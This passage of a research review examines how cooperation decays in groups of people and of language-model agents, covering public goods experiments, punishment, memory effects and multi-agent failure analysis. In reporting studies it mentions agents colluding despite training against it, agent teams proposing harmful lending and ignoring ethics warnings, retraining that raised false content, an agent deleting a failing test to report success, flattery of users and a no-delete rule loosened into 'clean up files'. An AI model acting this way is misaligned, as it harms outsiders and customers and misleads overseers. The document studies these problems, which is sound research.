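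In the first round, 67% of participants chose some kind of conditional strategy and 21.6% chose always to send nothing. In the last five rounds, only 29.6% of those who began as perfect matchers still chose that strategy most often, compared with 77.1% of those who began by sending nothing. Most of the change came from perfect matchers who switched to always sending nothing. Their expectations explain part of this, but even after allowing for them, the odds of choosing a conditional strategy fell by about 16% a round.

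Conditional cooperation could still explain the decline if people reciprocate attitudes as well as actions, and stop offering to match others once they learn that others would not match them. Andreozzi and colleagues tested this by showing half the participants their partners' full strategies, which should have sped up this change, but it made no difference. They therefore lean towards the explanation that participants learned about payoffs, but note that participants might also have cooperated early on because they could meet the same partner again, or someone who had met that partner.

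Some experiments grouped cooperative people together, and cooperation in those groups stayed high, as conditional cooperation predicts. Burton-Chellew and West caution that such grouping may also change which choices pay, and therefore what people learn.

Both processes probably contribute. The black box results show that learning alone can produce the decline, and the experiments with hidden payoffs show that learning matters in the ordinary game too. But neither result explains why some people keep giving after being told exactly what it costs them.

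### Starting again

In 1988 the economist James Andreoni stopped a public goods game after contributions had declined, then restarted it, and people began to give again. If they had cut their giving only because they had learned that it didn't pay, a pause should not have made them forget. Fischbacher and Gächter cite this restart effect as evidence that learning alone doesn't explain the decline.

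Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, attributes this effect to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. A selfish person who thinks that the best amount to give depends on what others give has a reason to try contributing again when the others might be doing the same. In support, the study reports behaviour consistent with confusion when the other players were computers programmed to copy human decisions. Learning can then explain the restart effect, but only if people can play for many rounds and still misunderstand the game.

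A similar pattern occurs outside the laboratory. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, usually of five people, repaid a shared loan in monthly instalments, and every member lost access to further credit if the group did not repay in full. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share paid on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then jumped by about 4 points when the new loan began. Before each new loan, staff reminded members of their responsibilities to each other. After each restart, the share fell faster than it had during the previous loan.

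The borrowers had known the rules and mostly the same people for years, so Sabin and colleagues doubt that learning explains these rebounds. The cash from a new loan could also explain them, but the timing of first payments, however small, followed much the same pattern. In interviews, borrowers described other members as "relaxed" or "tired of paying". The researchers conclude that the motivation to cooperate wears off by itself and that a reminder restores it for a while.

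This would be a third explanation, but it may not describe drift as defined here. Some groups repaid most of a loan and still lost their credit, so members who paid late often acted against their own long-term interest. The game also differs, because a borrower can gain by making the payment that completes the instalment, whereas giving a token in the laboratory game always loses the giver 0.6.

### Punishment and the size of the fine

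If people give less because withholding pays, a fine that makes withholding unprofitable should stop the decline. Withholding a token gains 0.6, so the fine must exceed 0.6 per withheld token. If others detect only half of the withholding, the fine must exceed 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, because the player pays it only half the time. In general, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection.

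Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter made the experimental test of punishment well known in 2000, when they let players pay to reduce each other's earnings. Adding punishment partway through a game also gives players a fresh start, which could raise contributions by itself. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* controls for this with a group that stops after ten rounds and then resumes under the same rules.

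Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, avoided the problem by giving separate groups different rules from the start. They had 56 groups of four play the standard game for 40 rounds. In some groups, players could spend one lab dollar to cut another player's earnings for that round by 10%. In others, players could send disapproval ratings, which cost nobody anything.

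Under these rules, a free rider among three full contributors earns 44, compared with 32 for giving everything. Two lab dollars of punishment would reduce the free rider's earnings to 35.2, so withholding would still pay more. Three would reduce them to 30.8, so giving everything would pay more.

Giving rose at first both in groups that could express disapproval and in groups that could punish. It kept rising in the groups with punishment, which in the last seven rounds gave about 31 lab dollars more per round, out of a possible 80, than groups with neither option. In the groups with disapproval alone, it fell back to the level of groups with neither. People apparently learned that disapproval had no consequences, which fits payoff-based learning. But conditional cooperators might also have withdrawn because disapproval failed to make free riders give, so the experiment does not fully separate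 the two explanations. Neither explains the pattern in the groups without either option, where giving fell, recovered to its starting level around the middle of the game and then fell again.

Punishment also used up much of the money gained from higher contributions. Each extra lab dollar given adds 0.6 to the group's earnings. In the first seven rounds, groups with punishment gave about 13 lab dollars more per round than groups with neither option, which should have raised their earnings by about 8. They earned 14 less, so the punishment must have cost them about 22. In the last seven rounds, the extra giving was worth about 19 and the punishment cost about 13, leaving a gain of 6 that was not statistically significant.

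Paying to punish is itself a contribution to a public good. Suppose one player spends the three lab dollars needed to deter the free rider, who gives all 20 tokens in the next round. Each of the other three members gains 8, but only the punisher has paid. In a fixed group, the punisher still gains 5 overall, but would have done better if someone else had paid. If groups change every round, the benefit goes to strangers in the free rider's next group, and the punisher is left 3 lab dollars worse off.

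People who learn from their own payoffs may therefore learn to stop punishing. Punishing lowers their payoff immediately and with certainty, while the benefit comes later and depends on how someone else reacts. Where everyone already contributes, the willingness to punish can also disappear unnoticed, like the unused punishments in evolving populations.

Sparks and colleagues found no significant fall in punishment over 40 rounds, and in many groups players used little or none towards the end. Their data cannot show whether these players would still have paid to punish someone who began to withhold contributions. An experimenter could find out by adding a free rider to a group that had cooperated for a long time.

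## What happens in groups of language model agents

A language model agent is a large language model that acts over many steps, with memory or tools, often among other such agents. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed during use, so it does not update after each round as a Q-learner does. Its behaviour can still change as its prompt, the text it works from, fills with a record of past events. A group can also change because agents or their owners copy whatever earned the most, or because developers retrain a model on competitive results, as in the experiments where reinforcement learning made language models greedy. Many studies measure only how much these agents cooperate, not how their cooperation changes, so studies that follow a group over time are the most useful here.

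### A growing record in the prompt

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate better when they can see more of the past. Two or three copies of the same model played a game for up to 500 rounds, with instructions to aim for a high long-run total. The prompt showed between 0 and 80 past rounds. The researchers ran each setting three times, using seven models and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game (one player invests and the other may share the returns) and the traveller's dilemma (each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price).

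With no record of past rounds, most models defected in the public goods and trust games. Cooperation usually peaked when the agents could see a few past rounds. With longer records, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 visible rounds | With 10 | With 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
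| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51% | 32% | 10% |

Llama-3.3-70B maintained cooperation best, with almost full cooperation in three games, but in the trust game its cooperation rate fell from 100% with one visible round to 33% with ten. Mistral-7B's cooperation declined in all four games.

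Agents shown a long record of past rounds can still see old defections. If each of two players defects by accident 1% of the time, a two-round record contains no defection 96% of the time, but an 80-round record only 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues think a stray defection provokes retaliation, and the record of both then makes further defection more likely. As the record grew, words about trust and lasting cooperation became rarer in the agents' written reasoning, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common.

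To test whether the record's content or its length reduced cooperation, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so length alone had not caused the decline. Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning made the most difference, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without it and 7% with it.

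The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. This makes the result weaker evidence that looking ahead protects cooperation.

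These experiments compare groups whose agents can see different numbers of past rounds, rather than following one group as it changes. An agent that can see the last 80 rounds starts with an empty record, so cooperation probably falls during the game, but the averages don't show when. It is also unclear whether the agents were responding to their payoffs, as drift requires, or just continuing a pattern in their prompts.

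Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) followed agents from round to round in *Alignment Tipping Process*. In one experiment, a single agent solved maths problems either by direct reasoning, with a penalty of 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or more than about 42 on an easy one.

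The agents built up a record of up to five easy problems and then faced hard ones. A small Qwen model that the researchers had trained to use the tool cut its use from 57% of hard problems to 17%, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. Tool use and accuracy also fell in the other three models. The agents' behaviour changed with experience, but each agent worked alone, so the result is evidence about how a record can weaken a trained habit, not about cooperation.

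### Whether agents unravel as people do

People who play many games with a known last round tend to defect a little earlier as they gain experience. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in groups of five agents playing a game with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Every pair played ten rounds, then the group started again with an anonymous record of all earlier games. It tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

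The agents' first defections did not follow the clear pattern found in people. Some agents defected early or switched back and forth, so cooperation could break down without defection starting in the last round and spreading to earlier ones. Steady cooperators, who limited the unravelling in Mao and colleagues' experiment, had mixed effects. When prompts told two of the five agents to be steady cooperators, the others cooperated more in two models, about the same in a third and less in the remaining two.

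Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows how it came to defect. It estimated the probability p that its partner would cooperate, then compared the expected payoff from cooperating, 3p, with that from defecting, 4p + 1. The payoff from defecting is always higher in this comparison because the model, like an independent learner, treated p as independent of its own choice.

Jung and colleagues partly corrected this by adding one sentence to the prompt, which said that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. With that sentence, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. It did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which was already more likely to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Short foresight in such agents can therefore come partly from the prompt.

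### Copying what worked

Han and colleagues also studied imitation. In each of three rounds, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided whether to collude and then saw what all the others had done and earned. Colluding multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if enough agents joined in and by 0.8 if too few did, while staying out left it unchanged. Colluding raises an agent's capital on average if success is more likely than not. If the other seven agents each collude independently with the same probability, this requires that probability to be above about 9% when success takes two colluders, 36% when it takes four, 64% when it takes six and 91% when it takes all eight.

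The results fit this calculation. Collusion rose from round to round when success required two or four colluders, and fell, often almost to zero, when it required six or eight. Training against collusion lowered the starting rate but did not stop the rise. With a threshold of four, the original model colluded in 77% of first-round decisions and the version most affected by this training in 36%. In one run with that version, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

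The evidence is thin, because the percentages match only 56 decisions, one by each of eight agents in seven scenarios. The wording may also have contributed to the result, since the scenario in that run described colluding as sharing information. For the agents, the game is a stag hunt, and they moved towards the outcome that gave them a higher payoff. Any loss fell on outsiders, so the agents moved away from a trained rule rather than from cooperation.

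In the same paper's bargaining experiment with eight agents, untrained Qwen agents and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly abandoned the side they were told to represent over six rounds, but agents trained for their roles seldom did.

Copying can change a group even if its members cannot observe each other. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. The agents received no feedback and did not know how they earned money. Across ten runs with a penalty for wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Across ten runs with a charge for each unit of text produced, it fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated less accurately.

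This experiment shows that selection can produce a harmful change that no agent aims at, although it was not a social dilemma. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran ten controls in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in these controls. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording the prompts may have had an effect of its own. They note that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes had no such control. In that experiment, cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o.

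Experiments on copying in social dilemmas have given conflicting results. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies took over groups of 64 in all three games, while groups of four stayed more cooperative in two of them. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Its models wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma as programs. Group size may explain part of the difference, because a player in a pair can punish a defector directly, while a player who punishes by withholding from a common fund also hurts everyone who contributed. The choice of model mattered too, since Gemini 2.5 Flash produced aggressive outcomes in up to 77% of runs from biased starting populations.

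### Training on the choices of customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, retrained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or attention. For each product, election candidate or news event, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. They trained the model on the winning message and, in a second method, also on the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new cases per task, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content.

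The table gives results for the second method. An untrained model would win half of its contests against itself, so a gain of 5 points means winning 55%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate, in points | False content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
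| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content rose in five of the six rows. The largest relative increase, for Qwen on social media, was 189%, or about 3 percentage points. Llama's 0.3-point rise in sales was smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so becoming more popular did not always require more false content.

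Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. The increase in harm was less consistent. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales claims and populist campaign language still increased on average, but false election claims did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

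El and Zou describe their results as a possible race to the bottom, but they did not train rival models against each other over time. Their figures do suggest how such a race could work. If one of two Llama sellers retrains, it wins about 56% of customers. If both retrain, each should go back to winning half. Both have then paid for training without gaining sales, so they end up a little worse off. The rest of the loss falls on their customers, who now see slightly more false claims.

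### Agents that barely respond to payoffs

Drift requires agents to respond to their own payoffs, and some language models hardly respond to theirs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of the 120-unit target, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Reaching the target with equal shares leaves each player 20 units, while contributing nothing leaves 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does best to contribute nothing if p is below one half, and exactly 120 units if p is above one half.

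Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, although this could only lose them money. The table shows the results after the researchers replaced moral terms in the prompt with neutral ones and added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

| Model | Units contributed at no risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, own payoff stressed | 10% risk, own payoff stressed | 90% risk, own payoff stressed |
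|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to a fair share at high risk. Neutral wording alone changed little, so the stated goal accounted for most of the change. Claude, Gemini and GPT could usually identify the strategy with the higher average payoff, but with the ordinary prompt they contributed about the same at low and high risk.

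Qwen3-235B contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the tenth, so groups made up only of this model reached the target in 2% of games. This resembles the end-of-game defection seen in people, but it looks more like a fixed pattern than a response to payoffs, because the model also stopped when its partners were certain to contribute and its last 2 units would have secured the target. At 90% risk, stopping left it with an average of 2.2 units instead of 20.

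A population of models can change even if the models themselves do not adapt, because their owners may replace the ones that earn less. Within any group, the player who contributes less earns more than its partners, as long as a catastrophe is not certain. If one Qwen agent stops contributing early beside five fair contributors at 90% risk, it averages 2.2 units and they average 2. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to simulate copying. In a population of six agents, selection favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

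In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Agents could then do better than a Qwen agent by belonging to a group that succeeded, which gave each member 20 units. This result does not contradict the finding that groups of 64 turn selfish, because the groups that shared a payoff always had six agents, even in the population of 30.

### Rules that sustain cooperation

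*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making cooperation advantageous. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in the same four kinds of game that Liu and colleagues used, with instructions to maximise their own points. In single games with no added rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, which is low cooperation from the start rather than a drift away from it.

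In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 points, mutual defection 1, exploiting a cooperator 3 and being exploited 0. The researchers added one of these rules at a time:

- With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of another round and saw the last three.
- With reputation, partners changed every round, but players saw each new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
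- With mediation, players could let a third party choose for them. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for one who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and refusing earns at most 1.
- With contracts, players could agree to payments that depend on their moves. If a defector must pay the other player 2 points, exploiting a cooperator earns only 1, so cooperation pays better.

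The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rule | Average with an equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
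| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection brought the population almost to full cooperation under repetition, mediation or contracts, but removed what little cooperation there was when no such rule applied. So whether competition between agents erodes or increases cooperation depends on what the rules reward. However, the simulation could not have shown an indirect invasion, because it only changed the shares of six existing models and never introduced new ones.

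Reputation worked poorly, although in theory the fuller version can sustain cooperation as well as repetition can. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, and more information about past partners lowered cooperation slightly. Changing partners does not reduce cooperation in all models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more with fixed partners, but most of the open models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed.

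The models in Tewolde and colleagues' single games almost always defected, while those Huynh and colleagues studied were generous when they did not need to be. Instructions probably explain part of this contrast. Tewolde and colleagues' models were told to maximise their own points, while Huynh and colleagues' ordinary prompt stated no goal. Once Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a goal of maximising its own points, its contributions at zero risk almost disappeared.

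Models may also cooperate more in famous games because they are familiar with them. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect this is because the game is either simple or common in training data. In *The Memory Curse*, five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly in that game even with 80 visible rounds, but most of those five became less cooperative in at least one less familiar game. A test that uses only the prisoner's dilemma could therefore overestimate how well cooperation will last in other games.

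None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4. The newest models they cover include GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and even these two behaved differently when each model's own payoff was stressed. Luna contributed far less at 10% risk than at 90%, while Flash-Lite contributed the same amount at both.

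## How drift differs from a bug or a single agent's fault

When a group of agents stops cooperating, an engineer will usually look for the agent that went wrong. In a case of drift there may be no such agent. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Each agent does what its designer built it to do.
2. Each change passes the agent's own test, because it raises that agent's payoff given what the others are doing at the time.
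3. Together, the changes leave every agent worse off.

If all three are true, no component is defective, and repairing components won't restore cooperation. The two memoryless learners that gradually stopped cooperating are an example.

"Defective" here means failing to meet a specification. The argument does not settle whether the specification was wise or whether anyone should be held responsible for the result. The third premise proves little by itself, since one faulty agent can also make everyone worse off.

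### Three tests

An investigator who can experiment with the agents has three ways to tell these cases apart:

- Audit each agent alone, with a partner whose moves the investigator controls, and compare its behaviour with its specification.
- Replace one agent with a sound agent of the same design, and see whether cooperation recovers.
- Restart from cooperation, using only agents that have passed the audit, and see whether the decline returns.

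The first example is a sign error. A company wants two memoryless learners to maximise the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. A sound learner's slope is 3 − 2y, where y is the partner's rate of cooperation. This is always positive, so the learner keeps increasing its cooperation. In the other learner's code, a programmer mistakenly puts a minus sign in front of the partner's payoff. That learner's slope becomes (−1 − y) − (4 − y), or −5, and it soon defects every time. The sound learner keeps cooperating and earns 0.

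Suppose two agents should both play tit-for-tat, but one misreads "copy the other player's last move" as "do the opposite". After a first round of cooperation, the misreader defects, then both defect, then only the other player defects, and then both cooperate again and the cycle repeats. Both agents average 2.25 points a round instead of 3, but only the misreader is at fault.

In the third case, two learners slide into defection while each maximises its own payoff, as its designer intended. With a partner whose cooperation rate is fixed at 50%, such a learner raises its average payoff from 1.65 to 3 by cutting its own cooperation rate from 90% to 0%, so it passes the audit.

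| Test | Sign error | Misread rule | Two selfish learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit each agent alone | One fails | One fails | Both pass |
| Replace one agent (the faulty one, if any) | Cooperation recovers | Cooperation recovers | Both still defect |
| Restart with agents that passed | No decline | No decline | Decline returns |

The replacement must have the same design as the agent it replaces. If a tit-for-tat player replaced one selfish learner, the other would learn to cooperate, but this wouldn't show that the first had malfunctioned. The audit matters because agents may share a fault. If both learners in the first case had the misplaced minus sign, the other would still defect after one was replaced. A restarted run may need to be long, since the Q-learners described earlier cooperated for about two million rounds before they stopped.

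A bug can even protect cooperation. If a programmer reversed the sign of each selfish learner's own payoff, both slopes would become positive, and the learners would eventually cooperate and earn 3 points each. Fixing the bug would reduce their earnings to 1 point each.

Formal work on responsibility uses a test similar to the replacement test. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) evaluates an agent's contribution by how the outcome would change if that agent had acted differently. Under mutual defection, either player could have raised the other's payoff from 1 to 5 by cooperating, but would have lost 1 point. So each contributed causally to the loss, though neither malfunctioned.

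Automated tools for diagnosing failures usually look for the agents at fault. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs a language model to list the agents that probably caused a failure, and to leave the list empty if it cannot confidently identify any. An empty list would be correct for drift, but the model would also return one if it had missed a faulty agent. Restarting the group would help distinguish drift from a missed fault.

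### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea behind the replacement test comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observed that most discussions of AI risk dealt with either misuse, where people use a system unethically, or accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. In both cases, changing one person's behaviour could make harm much less likely. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, and is changed by them. It assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

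In the stag hunt on a circle, one agent can matter very little. Suppose each of 200 players has a 1% chance of switching to hare by mistake in any round. The chance of at least one mistake that round, which is enough to start a collapse, is 86.6%. Replacing one player with somebody who never errs lowers it to 86.5%. The first player to err triggers the collapse, but the risk comes from the payoffs and from who plays with whom. In a pair, one agent is half the group, so it is much less safe to assume that the cause is structural.

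Structural causes and individual fault can also occur together. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. This was not pure drift, because an audit of that car alone would have found the disabled brake, but hiring more careful engineers would not have removed these pressures.

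Word choice affects who gets blamed. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", while "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault. The Uber case is a reason to resist that suggestion, because the engineers were under pressure but still made a dangerous choice.

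### How organisations move toward the limit of safety

Industrial safety researchers had met a similar problem long before. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as movement within three boundaries, past which the business fails, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers cut costs to keep the business from failing, and workers save effort to keep their workload acceptable. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, and these two pressures together push the variations toward the safety boundary.

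Backup protections can hide this movement. Suppose a ferry company makes 1,000 crossings a year and has three independent defences, each of which fails once in 100 crossings. An accident happens only if all three fail on the same crossing, which is about once in 1,000 years. If one department drops its defence to save time, the rate rises to once in ten years, so the department may see nothing go wrong for years. If a second department does the same, the company can expect ten accidents a year. Each department could think its own step was safe because it assumed the others' defences still worked.

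Rasmussen's main example is the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People responsible for ship design, harbours, cargo, passengers, schedules and crews had each made decisions that contributed to it, and in their daily work none of them could easily see how all these decisions combined. He argued that if an extra safety measure had prevented the "root cause" of such an accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it at some other time.

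This closely resembles drift when departments keep their own savings but share the cost of an accident. But it doesn't require a social dilemma, since a single worker saving effort can also move toward the limit. The model also explains why investigators so often find a culprit. Workers rarely follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following every rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice.

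Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people tend to adapt and use up the margin. Safety campaigns counter the pressure only while they last. He preferred to make the limits visible and let people learn to work near them. That may not be enough to stop drift in a social dilemma, where a fisherman can see exactly how the season is shrinking and still do better by adding gear.

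### Collusion, conflict and miscoordination

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues sort failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether we want them to cooperate. They call a failure to cooperate miscoordination if the agents have the same goal, and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competing sellers. Drift in the prisoner's dilemma falls under conflict, a term they use broadly for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for some agents without being worse for others. They expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems improve, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

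In one experiment, two models failed jointly although neither was defective. One was trained on US driving rules, which in the experiment told it to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which told it to pull left. Together they blocked the vehicle's path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model would pass an audit against its own rules, and giving both the same rules should remove the clash. The failure was not drift, because neither model gained anything by blocking the road and they had no earlier cooperation to lose.

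In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe "agentic alignment drift", the concept closest in name to drift away from cooperation. They argue that agents that behave well individually can, through repeated interaction, settle into patterns that audits of single agents do not reveal. In both kinds of drift, agents successfully pursue their own objectives and the group result is bad. But the paper's main example is collusion, in which agents cooperate more with each other at the expense of outsiders.

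They also explain the problem differently, tracing it partly to hidden, unintended goals that models acquire in training. An agent with such a goal has a defect, even if the audit missed it. The selfish learners in the prisoner's dilemma have no hidden goals, and anyone could read their objective in the code.

### Groups that behave differently from their members

Two recent studies support the claim that checks on individual agents can miss how a group behaves. Neither shows drift driven by payoffs.

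*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten, based on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies, an AI consultancy advised a client whose most profitable option would harm people. In the other two, a team wrote software with competing business and ethical goals. On all 12, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents.

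In one task, a bank asked for ideas to make its consumer lending more profitable. A single agent, Claude Opus 4.1, refused to target the most profitable customers and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of agents using the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

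The gap between teams and single agents remained when the researchers excluded refusals, and human raters who did not know which solutions came from teams also found it. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the division of work. Agents with narrow jobs lost sight of the ethical side of the whole task, and some ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns. The gap in the consultancy tasks was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5.

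The agents in each team shared one goal, so none could gain at another's expense. The bank's customers would have borne the harm. The study also compared teams with single agents, rather than following a team that began well and got worse.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of typically 50 agents choosing between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and picked a side. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and found that one formula fitted almost all the results. The probability of choosing the first opinion was

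½ · [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where m runs from −1, if everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, if everyone holds the first. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, that falls to 8%. For this β, a group can remain stuck on the side it would not otherwise choose as long as h is below about 0.27.

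This kind of trap was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with the ChatGPT model in the study. Temporary pressure could also push a group into the trap. On one question about gender, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. The original 50 adopted a new opinion and kept it after the researchers removed the 35.

The restart test distinguishes this from drift. A group that starts on its preferred side stays there unless pushed off, whereas two selfish learners leave cooperation on their own. The prompts also contained no payoffs. "Misaligned" here means opposed to the side the group would choose from an even start, which may not be the better side for people.

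### Other things called drift

Researchers use the word "drift" for several problems that can affect an agent with no rival. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses it for a gradual decline in the quality of agents' work over long runs. In the paper's simulation of 847 workflows, stable systems succeeded at 87.3% of tasks and systems that had drifted succeeded at 50.6%. These figures are projections, so they do not show how often real agents decline.

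*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes "constraint drift", in which a safety rule gradually stops governing what agents do. For example, an agent may summarise an instruction not to delete files outside one folder as "clean up irrelevant files". Rewards can contribute to drift, as when an agent deletes a failing test to report success, but a careless summary can also cause it when the agent has nothing to gain.

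*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single agent that chooses well according to a wrong model of the world. Its actions produce evidence that seems to confirm the model, so the error can last. For example, an assistant that cannot tell approval from accuracy may keep flattering its users because it takes their approval as proof that it is right. A better model of the world could correct this agent's behaviour, but two players with perfectly accurate models would still defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

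| Problem | Can it affect an agent working alone? | Do payoffs drive it? |
|---|---|---|
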